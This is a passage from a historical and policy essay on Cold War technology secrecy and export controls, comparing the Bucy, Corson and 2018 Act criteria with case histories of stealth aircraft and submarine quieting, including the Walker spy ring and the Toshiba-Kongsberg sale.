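These questions have no set score for approval. They were meant to help officials approve most product sales quickly and spend their time on the few dangerous deals. The task force accepted that some unwanted technology would get through.

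### The Corson panel's four conditions

By 1982 officials were also worried about universities, where foreign visitors could work alongside American scientists. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored the National Academies' study *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University.

The panel received secret briefings from the CIA, the FBI and other intelligence bodies, and six members saw more sensitive material. It also commissioned Alexander's *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition* (1982), a study of how science reached Soviet weapons designers. Intelligence officials said that Soviet and East European intelligence organisations had obtained about 70 per cent of the militarily significant technology the Soviet Union acquired. Scientists and students accounted for only a small percentage. The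 panel found no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a critical loss.

The panel recognised that this evidence was weaker than it sounds. The government had assigned an interagency committee to study the problem only in late 1981. To measure the damage, analysts would have had to trace information from an American laboratory into a particular Soviet weapon, many times over, which they could not do.

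The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met all four of these conditions:

1. **The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.** The science of aerodynamics has obvious military uses, but it was mature and changing slowly, so the panel thought it should stay open.
2. **It has identifiable direct military applications, or it is dual-use and involves production methods.** The panel compared these methods to a recipe, without which the scientific principles have little practical use. Research on monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made copies of a single antibody, was moving fast, but the panel saw no way it could produce a significant military advance.
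3. **Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.** Basic research might take ten to twenty years to find a use, often an unexpected one. To control it, the government would have had to restrict wide areas of science for an uncertain benefit.
4. **The United States is the only source, or any other friendly source controls the information equally well.** Otherwise a Soviet buyer could simply look elsewhere. Sweden and Switzerland, for example, had advanced industries but did not belong to CoCom.

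Research that met all four criteria did not automatically become secret. The panel advised officials to consider classification if government-funded work would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. It suggested milder contract terms for a small "gray area", such as university work on integrated circuits that extended into manufacturing methods. Under these terms, the government could bar citizens of certain countries from taking part in a project and could ask for up to 60 days to suggest changes to a manuscript, but the university would keep the right to publish.

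Corson's panel agreed with Bucy's task force that the main danger was long, hands-on work with a research team rather than a brief look at equipment. Bucy is listed as a contributor to the panel's study, so the two conclusions are not entirely independent.

The National Academies panel set strict criteria for secrecy because it thought secrecy would slow American research. Scientists would learn less from one another, find errors later and avoid restricted fields. As an example of the benefits of openness, the panel cited the free spread of information about the transistor in the early 1950s, which had helped the United States gain a great lead in electronics and computers. It called this open approach "security by accomplishment".

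It still wanted to keep secret those properties of actual weapons that would help an enemy develop countermeasures. But it thought the most important fact about a technology was probably that it existed, which a government can seldom hide. Even without spies, the use of the atomic bomb would have given trained scientists strong clues about how it worked.

### President Reagan's directive

On 21 September 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which cites the Corson study. It covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. Under the directive, the results should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the research, and it must consider whether to do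 so before awarding the money.

The directive's approach is simpler than the Corson panel's because it has no middle category of restricted but unclassified fundamental research. Its definition of fundamental research partly replaces the panel's four conditions by excluding proprietary research and industrial design, development and production, whose results companies or governments ordinarily restrict. A project that produces a manufacturing recipe may therefore fall outside the directive's protection.

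*Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, in *Physics Today*, welcomed the directive as a milestone in a debate that had run since the Bucy report. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was more critical, pointing to a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum. The directive allows restrictions on unclassified research where "applicable U.S. Statutes" provide for them, so its protection depends partly on what Congress enacts.

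### The factors in the 2018 Act

Congress returned to the problem in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 1758, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, requires the President to run a continuing process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not already covered by certain existing controls. The section does not define either kind of technology. Officials must take three factors into account:

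- how far foreign countries have developed the technology;
- what effect export controls may have on its development in the United States;
- how well the controls would limit its spread to foreign countries.

The Act's first factor, foreign development, resembles the Corson panel's fourth condition but is much less strict. The panel's test would have ruled out restrictions on university research if a foreign source had weak controls, whereas the Act only requires officials to consider foreign development before imposing a control. Under the second factor, officials must consider the harm to American research case by case, while the panel had cited that harm as a reason to set a high bar for every case.

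The Act also deals with foreign availability after a control is in place. The State Department must propose each identified technology to the relevant international control group. If the group has not added it within three years, the control does not end automatically, but the responsible agency may decide whether national security still justifies controlling it unilaterally.

Some exceptions resemble the Bucy task force's advice. Officials need not require a licence when a company sells a finished item with its associated technology, if it generally offers both to customers. They can also exempt equipment and operating instructions if these could not help the foreign buyer produce critical technologies.

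The Commerce Department was slow to use the section. It asked for public comments in 2019 and 2020, but the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission later criticised it for still not putting the law into effect, according to *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

The following table compares the tests.

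| Consideration | Bucy task force, 1976 | Corson panel, 1982 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military importance | Screening question | Required, unless dual-use with production methods | Must be essential to national security |
| Production know-how | Top priority | Can satisfy the second condition | Not a listed factor |
| Speed of change | Screening question | Required | Not a listed factor |
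| Size of rival's gain | Deny revolutionary gains | Must be significant and near-term | Not a listed factor |
| Foreign sources | Seek allied cooperation | No poorly controlled friendly source | Listed factor |
| Harm to domestic research | Keep research vigorous | Reason for strict conditions | Listed factor |
| Likely effectiveness | Focus on active transfers | Discussed, but not a separate condition | Listed factor |

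Bucy's and Corson's groups agreed most closely on fast-moving technology and manufacturing know-how. They disagreed more about how much certainty to require before restricting knowledge than about which knowledge was sensitive, partly because Bucy's group was looking at commercial exports and Corson's at university research.

### Did such controls work?

Neither inquiry compared technologies that the government had controlled with similar ones it had not. The inquiries' members could say through which routes foreign engineers learned the most, but they could not measure how much a rival would have achieved without the controls.

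The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, also concluded in *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) that the benefits and costs of controls are hard to measure. It expected their success to depend on the weapon, the target country's abilities, how easily the goods can be controlled, foreign cooperation and enforcement. On cooperation, it found that very few technologies useful to countries seeking weapons of mass destruction were produced only in the United States.

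Defense Department studies estimated that the Soviet military would save between $500 million and $1 billion a year if it could get the technology that export controls denied it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. These estimates are counterfactual, and the department that made them helped to run the controls.

In 1986 the CIA estimated that the Soviet semiconductor industry was eight or nine years behind the American one. Merton reports that the agency considered export controls only "possibly" a cause of the gap and put more blame on Soviet production and management.

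The Soviet Union also struggled to use technology it could buy. Xerox sold it 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found many idle years later, while 85 per cent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand. The Bucy task force believed that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had the people, resources and supporting industries to make good use of the technologies it studied. If the task force overestimated these capabilities, some of the know-how it wanted to protect would have helped Soviet industry less than it feared.

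## Case history: stealth aircraft

A Soviet physicist published the theory behind American stealth aircraft in 1962, more than a decade before American companies began designing them. The United States kept most of the rest secret: the aircraft's shape and materials, how precisely workers had to fit the parts together, and how strongly the finished aircraft reflected radar. Rivals have since learned some of this through announcements, espionage and a crash, and some kinds of knowledge have helped them much more than others.

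### The public theory

Engineers describe the strength of an aircraft's echo by its radar cross-section, roughly the size of a simple reflector that would return an equally strong echo. Designers have to reduce it enormously to hide an aircraft, because the distance at which a given radar detects a target depends on the fourth root of the cross-section:

detection range ∝ (radar cross-section)^¼

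Suppose a radar detects an ordinary fighter at 400 kilometres. It would still detect a fighter with a tenth of the radar cross-section at 225 kilometres. To bring the range down to 40 kilometres, the designers would have to cut the cross-section to a ten-thousandth of the ordinary fighter's.

To do that, they need to predict the echo from a drawing. A radar wave that hits metal sets electric currents flowing on the surface, and those currents produce the echo. An older method, physical optics, estimates the current at each point as if the point lay on an endless flat sheet. The estimate is good in the middle of a large panel but poor near an edge, where the sheet stops and the current behaves differently. Pyotr Ufimtsev, the Soviet physicist, worked out the missing part, which IEEE's *Physical theory of diffraction* calls the nonuniform or fringe current. His method adds its contribution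 to the older estimate:

echo = echo from the uniform currents + echo from the fringe currents

The fringe currents matter for stealth because a designer can tilt an aircraft's panels to reflect the beam away from the radar, and the edges then account for much of the remaining echo. In a lecture on the theory, Ufimtsev (2014) described approximate methods of this kind as limited in accuracy but good enough for useful estimates.

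Ufimtsev presented his theory at a Soviet symposium in 1962 and published a book on it the same year. The US Air Force translated the book in 1971 as *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* and left the translation unclassified. Lockheed's engineers used the theory to design the F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft. Ben Rich, who oversaw that project, called Ufimtsev's work the "Rosetta Stone" of stealth.

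The Soviet Union gained much less from the theory it had published. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020), a former Pentagon official's study of when to reveal secret weapons, reports that in 1984 the CIA was certain the Soviets had had no stealth programme in the 1970s. Soviet engineers might have been able to build a stealth aircraft if their government had asked for one. But publishing the theory ended up helping the Soviet Union's main rival, which had both a military need for it and an industry that could use it.

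### The secrets of design and manufacture

In November 1975 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid Lockheed and Northrop to design aircraft that radar could hardly detect and to build full-scale models for testing. Lockheed then built two small demonstrators in a highly classified programme called HAVE BLUE. The Air Force flew them against various radars, including real Soviet equipment, and found them virtually undetectable.

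Lockheed could use Ufimtsev's theory to predict which shapes would return a weak echo, but not to work out how to make them fly. Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, the company's most celebrated designer, believed that the angular shape that became the F-117 would never fly. He would have been right without fly-by-wire, in which a computer constantly adjusts the control surfaces. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) reports that the flight-control software drew on more than twenty years of work by dozens of people, and that Lockheed still had to adapt it to the F-117.

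Stealth also required very precise workmanship. Three loose screws whose heads stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch could make the aircraft easier to detect. A rival could learn from Ufimtsev's book why small raised edges matter, but not how to run a factory that avoids them.

These secrets would mainly help a rival build its own aircraft. The radar signature, which is the strength of the echo from each direction and at each frequency, would help a rival detect the American aircraft. An air-defence commander could use it to decide where to put radars and which frequencies to use.

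### What rivals learned in 1980, 1988 and 1999

The United States never fully hid its interest in stealth. The trade magazine *Aviation Week* reported in June 1975 that the Pentagon was funding work on a fighter that could escape radar, and later articles covered the contract for HAVE BLUE and the first test flights. On 22 August 1980 the defense secretary, Harold Brown, confirmed that the country was developing a technology that "alters the military balance significantly." A rival could now be sure that the Americans thought stealth worked and intended to pay for it. Brown did not disclose that the Air Force had started a programme in 1978 to build the F-117.

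The Air Force declared the F-117 operational in October 1983 and hid it at a new $200 million base in the Nevada desert. Newspapers and professional journals printed drawings of what it might look like. In 1986 the Testor company sold a model kit of an "F-19 Stealth Fighter", which bore little resemblance to the real aircraft. These guesses suggest that the government kept the aircraft's shape secret from the public long after the public knew the programme existed.

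On 10 November 1988 the Pentagon unveiled the F-117, and twelve days later it displayed Northrop's B-2 bomber. Foreign engineers could now compare the flat facets of the F-117 with the smooth curves of the B-2. But a photograph does not show an aircraft's sensors or software. *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) points out that a photograph is also a poor guide to radar cross-section, unless the designers have made an obvious mistake.

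Some people with access to the secrets tried to sell them. In 1981 the FBI discovered that an engineer at Hughes had sold the Soviets information on the B-2's radar, whose signals were meant to be hard to intercept. In 1984 it arrested a Northrop engineer on charges of trying to sell them B-2 secrets.

In 1999, on the fourth night of NATO's air war over Kosovo, Serbian air defences shot down an F-117 with SA-3 missiles. Mahnken attributes the loss to luck, simple tactics, Serbian adaptation to American methods and poor planning by overconfident American forces. The Serbs had no wreckage to study beforehand, but they could learn part of what they needed to know by observing how the Americans flew the aircraft during the war.

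The wreckage offered rivals physical pieces of the structure and its radar-absorbing materials, which they could not get from photographs. Serbia reportedly gave some to Russia, whose scientists are said to have used them to improve air defences against stealth aircraft. According to Gilli and Gilli, China also obtained the aircraft. It is hard to say how much either country gained, because neither has an interest in publishing the results.

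Secrecy also had drawbacks. The Air Force's directive for the B-2 made security the top priority, ahead of performance, schedule and cost. Secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15 per cent to the bomber's price. Members of Congress suspected the Pentagon of using classification to avoid scrutiny, and in 1986 the Air Force released a fact sheet that included the total cost. The same year, the Air Force nearly sent the F-117 to bomb Libya, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was reluctant to reveal that it existed.

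### Revealing stealth to make the Soviet Union spend

Green and Long treat a rival's response as a drawback of revealing a weapon. Mahnken adds that a government may want the rival to respond if the response is expensive enough.

The Soviet Union seemed likely to spend heavily in response. From 1945 to the early 1960s it spent more on air defence than on nuclear weapons, and even after intercontinental missiles arrived it spent about 15 per cent of its military budget on air defence. It had also overreacted before, launching two very expensive programmes, the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile, to counter American high-altitude, high-speed aircraft, most of which never entered service. Neither weapon was well suited to stopping the low-flying bombers that the United States deployed instead.

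After the F-117 entered service, Mahnken reports, the Soviet military increased its air-defence budget by 8 per cent a year to buy new radars, missiles and interceptors. At that rate, spending grows by almost half in five years. It is unclear how much of the increase was due to stealth, because the Soviet military already favoured air defence and also had to prepare for the B-1, a bomber that the United States was developing openly. The F-117 became operational in 1983 but remained secret until 1988, so if the spending rose soon after 1983, the plane's unveiling can't have caused the increase. Soviet planners might have been responding to Brown's announcement, to press reports or to their own spies.

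The American disclosures also had domestic motives, so if they did drain the Soviet treasury, this was at least partly a fortunate side effect. Brown spoke during an election campaign, partly to deflect criticism of President Carter for cancelling an earlier version of the B-1, and partly because the F-117 would soon need a budget too large to hide. The Reagan administration had accused Carter's of playing politics with stealth, so it waited until just after the 1988 election to reveal the F-117.

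Mahnken suggests that leaders deciding whether to reveal a weapon should consider:

- how important the rival thinks it is;
- how the rival's bureaucracy is likely to respond;
- how quickly the rival could counter it;
- how much effort that would take;
- how soon their own side could take the next step.

To answer these questions, a government needs good intelligence about its rival. Few governments can count on a source as well placed as Adolf Tolkachev, a chief designer at a Soviet radar bureau who spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985.

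### Why stolen plans may not be enough

Gilli and Gilli think weapons have become harder for a rising power to copy, although political scientists have often assumed that copying is cheap and that the internet has made it easier. They think the reason is that weapons have become so much more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used 1,000 lines of software, the F-22 used 1.7 million, and the F-35 used 5.6 million. Each new part can interfere with many others, so the number of possible faults rises much faster than the number of parts.

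This makes copying harder in two ways. First, a country needs its own laboratories, test sites, precision factories and experienced workers before it can use foreign designs. Economists call this absorptive capacity. During the First World War, car makers could start making aircraft and tanks with much of the equipment and know-how they already had. A modern car factory would be little help in making a stealth fighter, because the methods and tolerances are too different.

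The second difficulty is tacit knowledge. Engineers learn through years of testing which compromises work, and they often cannot fully explain their choices. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. A defector from a team that size could teach a rival only a fraction of what the team knew.

The United States has sometimes struggled to copy its own work. In the 1990s and again in 2005, it failed to reproduce Fogbank, a material for nuclear warheads that it had made in the 1980s. It had kept few records of the process, and nearly all the experts had retired or left. Success took ten years and more than $90 million. A study that the Air Force commissioned in 2017 found that restarting production of the F-22, which had ended only six years earlier, would cost $10 billion. That sum presumably includes new tools and contracts with suppliers, so it doesn't measure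 lost knowledge alone, but it does show that a country needs much more than blueprints to restart production.

### Germany's battleships and China's fighter

Gilli and Gilli test their theory by comparing two attempts at imitation. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that combined heavy long-range guns with turbine engines and made every older battleship obsolete. Germany was poorly prepared to copy it. The German navy had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships and had ignored intelligence about the new design. Its chief, Admiral Tirpitz, had obstructed German research on turbines.

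Germany nevertheless caught up within three to five years. By 1910 or 1911, even German companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines. Six-inch armour from the steelmaker Krupp was about as effective as eight-inch British armour. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, British ships hit their targets with 2.45 per cent of their shells and German ships with 2.3 per cent. Training and visibility also affect hit rates, but these rates give no reason to think that German equipment was far behind.

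China's attempt to match the F-22, which entered American service in 2005, should have been easier. China's economy grew by 3,092 per cent between 1991 and 2017, while Germany's grew by 88 per cent between 1890 and 1916. Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about fifty terabytes of data, including stealth fighter designs and blueprints. China also recruited former engineers from Western aerospace companies, bought foreign engines and radars to study, and had Russian specialists teach its workers to assemble the Su-27 fighter.

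Engines remained a problem despite all this help. When the J-20, China's first stealth fighter, first flew in January 2011, China had not begun serial production of its own high-performance WS-10 engine, although it claimed to have mastered the design a few years earlier (Cheung 2011). China spent some $22 billion developing an engine for its combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. The more advanced engine intended for the J-20 exploded during a ground test in 2015, and engineers had reportedly still not found the main cause of its problems in 2018. Meanwhile, the J-20 used Russian engines and then an older Chinese type, neither of which let it supercruise (fly efficiently at supersonic speed).

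Even older aircraft were hard to copy. China broke its licensing agreement with Russia to build its own version of the Su-27. At one point, the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for those in the Russian aircraft.

Gilli and Gilli concluded that, by 2019, imitation had saved China little time or money. The J-20 took about twenty years from launch to service, roughly as long as the F-22. They cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20 and $143 million for each F-22, and describe the saving as 14 to 20 per cent, although those prices imply 16 to 30 per cent. The comparison of development times may also understate what China gained. The Americans were the world's leading makers of combat aircraft when they started the F-22, whereas China's experience was largely limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. China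 may have needed a great deal of foreign technology to develop the J-20 in the same time from so far behind.

The evidence on electronics is thinner. Gilli and Gilli had little information about the J-20's radar or its ability to combine data from different sensors, so they relied on Chinese media reports of trouble with its flight-control software. They reasoned that a country struggling with flight-control software would probably not have mastered the harder software for radar and combining sensor data. That is plausible, but China could have put its best programmers to work on the radar.

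### Disagreement over the comparison

In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), Robert Farley, an American scholar of military affairs, doubted that the battleship and the fighter were similar enough to compare. He noted that the Dreadnought mostly combined existing technologies in a new way, whereas stealth required cutting-edge research. Japan and the United States thought of a ship with only heavy guns before Britain did, but built theirs more slowly. Farley thought precision-guided weapons would make a better modern comparison, since they also combine existing technologies, and China seems to have mastered them more successfully than stealth.

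This is a serious problem for a theory that rests mainly on two cases. Germany may have caught up quickly because the Dreadnought was simple, or because Germany already had most of what it needed to build one. China's success with guided weapons suggests that the second explanation still matters. A rival may be able to copy a modern weapon quickly if it already makes the parts, while needing a new material or a new kind of engine could delay it for decades.

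Farley also observed that China was behind only the United States in stealth and ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that stealth had spread remarkably slowly given how much rivals knew. Ufimtsev had published the principles in 1962, American professors had published technical insights since the 1980s, and Russia and China had examined the F-117 wreck. Yet thirty years after the first stealth aircraft entered service, only the United States had a bomber like the B-2. They added that being second may be worth little when a small defect can make an aircraft detectable. That argument is most persuasive for a fight between the United States and China. Taiwan or India would have to worry about a Chinese stealth fighter even if it were inferior to the F-22.

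Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, had been more worried about copying than Gilli and Gilli were. In earlier work that they quote, he warned that military technology could become "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products. Horowitz and Pasandideh debated the question with them in the journal *International Security* in 2019. Gilli and Gilli argue that looting is not easy because stealth coatings and fighter engines have few commercial equivalents. Their reasoning is less reassuring for weapons that use ordinary commercial chips, cameras or software, since a rival can buy those parts and already has people who know how to use them.

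### China's stealth fighters in 2026

Since 2019 China has made progress on the engine, the weakness for which Gilli and Gilli had the best evidence. The J-20 is now entering service with the Chinese-made WS-15, according to 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* (2026). Analysts estimate that the WS-15 is, on paper, more powerful than the F-22's engine, but its reliability, which earlier Chinese engines lacked, remains unproven. *Powering Proliferation* (Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues) also treats China as a potentially serious new competitor in military jet engines, which only a handful of countries can make.

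China has also shown a second stealth fighter, the J-35, and has flown newer designs without tails, so the J-20 looks less like a one-off effort. How well these aircraft hide from radar is uncertain, since outsiders have mostly photographs to go on.

Gilli and Gilli's account holds up better as a claim about delay than as a forecast of lasting American superiority, though they did say that China was not destined to fail. China spent billions of dollars and ran one of the largest espionage campaigns on record, yet the J-20 got the engine its designers wanted only about fifteen years after its first flight. Tacit knowledge gives the leader a head start, but rivals can acquire that knowledge through their own trial and error, so the lead shrinks unless the leader keeps improving.

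### Copying the aircraft and detecting it

Blueprints help little with copying, but a government may still have reasons to pay 10 to 15 per cent extra for a secret bomber. One reason is that secrecy rules cover people as well as documents, so they also restrict the hands-on teaching that worried the Bucy task force most.

A stronger argument for secrecy is that it delays countermeasures, which a rival can develop even if it can't build the aircraft. According to Mahnken, the security around stealth mainly denied the Soviets the details they needed to start on an effective defence.

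A US intelligence estimate of 1985 shows both the promise and the limits of this. It concluded that the Soviets knew of American plans for stealth aircraft, but that their air defences would remain vulnerable for at least another decade. Most of the reasons it gave had little to do with American secrecy:

- Soviet sensors and information-processing systems had serious limitations;
- the air-defence network was huge and expensive to change;
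- the Soviets lacked sophisticated measurement ranges, where engineers test how objects reflect radar;
- new Soviet systems took a long time to develop.

The Soviet Union would thus have needed years to respond even with a complete file on the F-117. But American measurements would have been especially valuable to a country without good measurement ranges, because it could not easily have produced its own. The ten-year estimate doesn't separate the years due to secrecy from those due to the limits of Soviet industry.

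Countermeasures can also improve without a leak. Gilli and Gilli note that better radars and signal processing have already eroded some of the advantages of early stealth aircraft, so the F-117's signature is less useful to a rival now than it was in 1985. But if a rival stole the signature of an aircraft still in service, that signature would be hard to change. After the loss over Serbia, the Air Force was able to change its routes and tactics. If a rival learned the angles and frequencies at which a bomber is easiest to detect, the Air Force could perhaps improve the coatings, but it would have to fly much the same shape for decades.

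## Case history: submarines

Submarines, like stealth aircraft, are most useful when an enemy can't find them. Seawater blocks radar but carries sound a long way, so navies hunt submerged boats mainly by listening. Whether a boat can hide depends on its acoustic signature (the pattern of sounds it makes) and on how far away the enemy can hear it. A navy can measure its own boats' signatures but usually has to guess the distance, because the enemy keeps the quality of its listening equipment secret.

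During the Cold War, the United States needed to keep secret both how it made its own submarines quiet and how well it could hear Soviet ones. A spy ring gave away much about its ability to hear Soviet submarines. Japanese and Norwegian companies sold the Soviet Union machines that helped it catch up in making submarines quiet.

### What a listener hears

Nuclear power let submarines stay submerged for a whole patrol, but it also made them noisy. A diesel submarine can switch to batteries and become very quiet for a while. In the first nuclear submarines, the pumps that cooled the reactor ran all the time, and the gears between the turbines and the propeller added more noise.

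Some of this sound is a hiss spread over many frequencies, made by water flowing over the hull and by cavitation, in which bubbles form and collapse around the propeller blades. The rest is steady notes, which engineers call tonals, from pumps, generators, gears and the propeller. The propeller makes them because its blades keep cutting through the uneven wake behind the hull (Wrubel 1989, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*). A propeller with seven blades that turns twice a second makes a note at 14 cycles per second, and notes this low travel very far.

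American engineers built filters that let through only a narrow band of frequencies around the note they were looking for. Little of the ocean's background noise falls within that band, so even a faint note can stand out. The Navy used these filters with SOSUS, a network of underwater microphones that began with a test array in the Bahamas in 1951. Early experiments without the filters had detected ships about 100 miles away. With the filters, SOSUS could sometimes detect a submarine across an ocean basin.

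SOSUS could only narrow a submarine's location to an area, sometimes a very large one, which aircraft or other submarines then had to search. Their crews spent much of their time chasing merchant ships and marine life. The computers of the day could also check only a limited number of frequencies, so operators had to know in advance which ones mattered. American submarine crews learned this by following Soviet boats and recording their sounds.

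How much quieting helps depends on how the sound spreads. If it spreads equally in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so

detection range ∝ (radiated sound power)^½

If an enemy can hear a submarine at 100 miles, cutting the submarine's sound power to a hundredth would reduce that range to 10 miles. The same cut in an aircraft's radar cross-section would reduce a 100-mile detection range only to about 32 miles, because a radar signal has to travel out and back. Where a layer of the ocean traps the sound, it spreads mostly sideways, so quieting shortens the range even more.

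### How to build a quieter submarine

Designers can put the pumps, turbines and generators on a platform, called a raft, that rests on flexible supports, so less vibration reaches the hull and the water. The US Navy used rafts in the Thresher class, the first quiet nuclear submarines, which entered service in the early 1960s.

Designers can make the propeller quieter by sweeping its blades back so that each one enters the wake gradually, which weakens the note. The blades also need a smooth, exact surface, because irregularities encourage cavitation. A submarine propeller is several metres across and curves in several directions, so cutting it precisely takes a very large milling machine that can move along many axes at once. An engineer who knows the right shape but has no such machine may be unable to make the propeller.

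The work continues after the boat leaves the shipyard. Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that all these methods need skilled technicians to maintain them.

### The Walker spy ring

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, spied for the Soviet Union for about 17 years, including almost a decade after he retired from the Navy. His brother and son were part of his spy ring. According to ClearanceJobs' *Codename Wind Flyer* (2022), the FBI opened a full investigation in March 1985 and arrested him on 20 May, after he dropped off classified material.

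Walker's spy ring let Moscow decipher secure US Navy communications from 1967 to 1984, according to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*. Walker also handed over war plans, technical manuals and operational orders, The Independent reported. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger concluded that the Soviet Union had gained data on weapons and sensors and knowledge of American naval tactics, according to USNI News' *John Walker Spy Ring* (2014).

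The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) found that a reasonable analyst could have inferred from official American statements that the United States was hunting Soviet missile submarines. Public statements revealed much less about how often the tracking succeeded, at what range and from which sounds. Soviet officers who obtained an American report of a contact could have compared it with their own boat's position that day.

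Tracking those boats was one of the hidden capabilities that Green and Long studied. The Soviets could counter it with quieter submarines, but these would take years to build, so American tracking could keep working for some time after Walker revealed it. The Navy did not know about the leak for most of those 17 years.

American officials later chose to reveal part of what they were doing. In 1985 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that American submarines would attack Soviet missile submarines "in the first five minutes of the war", according to the Submarine Force Museum. Until 2000, the Navy did not reveal details of how it trailed the Soviet submarines. It could use the threat to impress Soviet leaders while hiding much of its method, although Walker had already given away some of it.

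### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

Early in 1980, a Soviet trade organisation called Tekmashimport, which had links to the KGB, contacted Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian manufacturer, agreed to supply the computers that would guide the machines. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) lists what they sold:

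| Seller and date | Equipment | How the seller described it |
|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine, 1981 | Four nine-axis milling machines, for propellers up to 30 feet across ($17.4 million) | A simpler model, for a civilian site in Leningrad |
| Kongsberg, 1981 | Numerical controllers, with software for designing and producing propellers | Spare parts, for use with less capable machines |
| Toshiba Machine, 1983 | Four five-axis milling machines for giant propellers ($10.7 million) | Drilling machines |

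CoCom's rules barred the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes to the Soviet Union. The companies told their governments that the 1981 machines had only two, and both governments approved the exports. The machines went to Leningrad, where the Baltic factory had two of the largest installed by December 1983. The smaller machines were running by late 1984. The contracts included five years of service along with the keystone equipment.

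Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. Some claimed that the sale had made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter. If that meant a twentieth of the sound power, a detection range of 100 miles would fall to about 22 miles by the formula above.

Merton calls a widely quoted cost estimate of $30 billion hyperbolic because it rested mainly on the claim that the United States would have to replace its entire fleet of nuclear submarines. American submarines would be no easier to hear just because Soviet ones were quieter, though American crews might have to get closer to detect the Soviet boats. A more useful estimate would count what the Navy had to spend on new sensors, submarines and patrols to regain its earlier ability to find Soviet submarines.

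The Japanese government banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which was estimated to cost the company more than $100 million, several times the value of the two sales. The risk would have made little sense for a company that expected to be caught, but Toshiba Machine had reason to think officials would accept its description of the machines.

### What made Soviet submarines quieter?

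Soviet quieting began before the milling machines arrived. The Victor III, an attack submarine whose quietness surprised the US Navy, first went to sea in 1978, three years before Toshiba Machine signed its contract. Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, admitted to the Senate in 1984 that the Navy had misjudged how quiet the submarine was.

Watkins also said that microphones towed behind a ship or submarine had worked against the Victor III every time they covered low frequencies, and that the Navy wanted to listen for the tones made by the propeller blades. This suggests that Soviet engineers had already quietened much of the machinery, probably with rafts, but had not yet quietened the propeller, which the Toshiba machines could help them do.

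The next Soviet attack submarine, the Akula, arrived in the mid-1980s. It made no strong tones for American filters to detect, and it was about as quiet as many American submarines then in service. One participant in the searches recalled that "the entire Navy had to deploy" to find and follow a single boat.

The simplest explanation is that domestic engineering made the machinery quieter and imported tools improved the propeller. But the factory had only two of the large machines in place by the end of 1983, so an Akula that went to sea soon afterwards must have had either one of the first propellers those machines made or one that Soviet engineers had found another way to make.

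It is also unclear whether anyone discovered the sale by noticing that Soviet submarines had become quieter. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison of Cold War export controls with those on China, dates the discovery to 1987, when American analysts noticed unusually advanced propellers on Soviet submarines. Merton gives 1982, before the factory had installed the machines. If that date is right, quieter propellers made on those machines cannot have been the clue. King's College London reports that an employee of Wako Koeki may instead have told CoCom about the sale after trying to blackmail his colleagues. An informant's report would prove the sale, but it would not show whether the machines had made any submarine quieter.

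The Soviet Union had other possible sources of equipment besides Toshiba. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, reports that since the early 1970s Kongsberg had worked with machine tool companies in France, Germany, Italy and Britain to sell potentially dangerous equipment to the Soviets. Some of the submarine quieting that looks like the result of domestic work may therefore have depended on earlier imports. Blocking the Japanese sale might also have done little if the Soviet Union could have bought similar machines elsewhere.

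Walker's contribution is even harder to measure. Wrubel, drawing on press reports, writes that Walker's ring warned the Soviet Union about its noisy propellers and that this prompted the search for machine tools. The order of events fits, but in 1976, about nine years after Walker began spying, American experts found that the new Delta-class missile submarines were still loud, not quiet as they had predicted. Long design times could explain some of the delay. Soviet engineers also did not need Walker to tell them that their boats were loud, because they could measure the noise themselves. He may have mattered more by convincing Soviet leaders that the Americans were exploiting the noise and that quieting was worth paying for.

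Three kinds of records would help to separate the causes:

- **Noise measurements of individual submarines.** The best comparison would be one boat before and after it got a new propeller, with nothing else changed.
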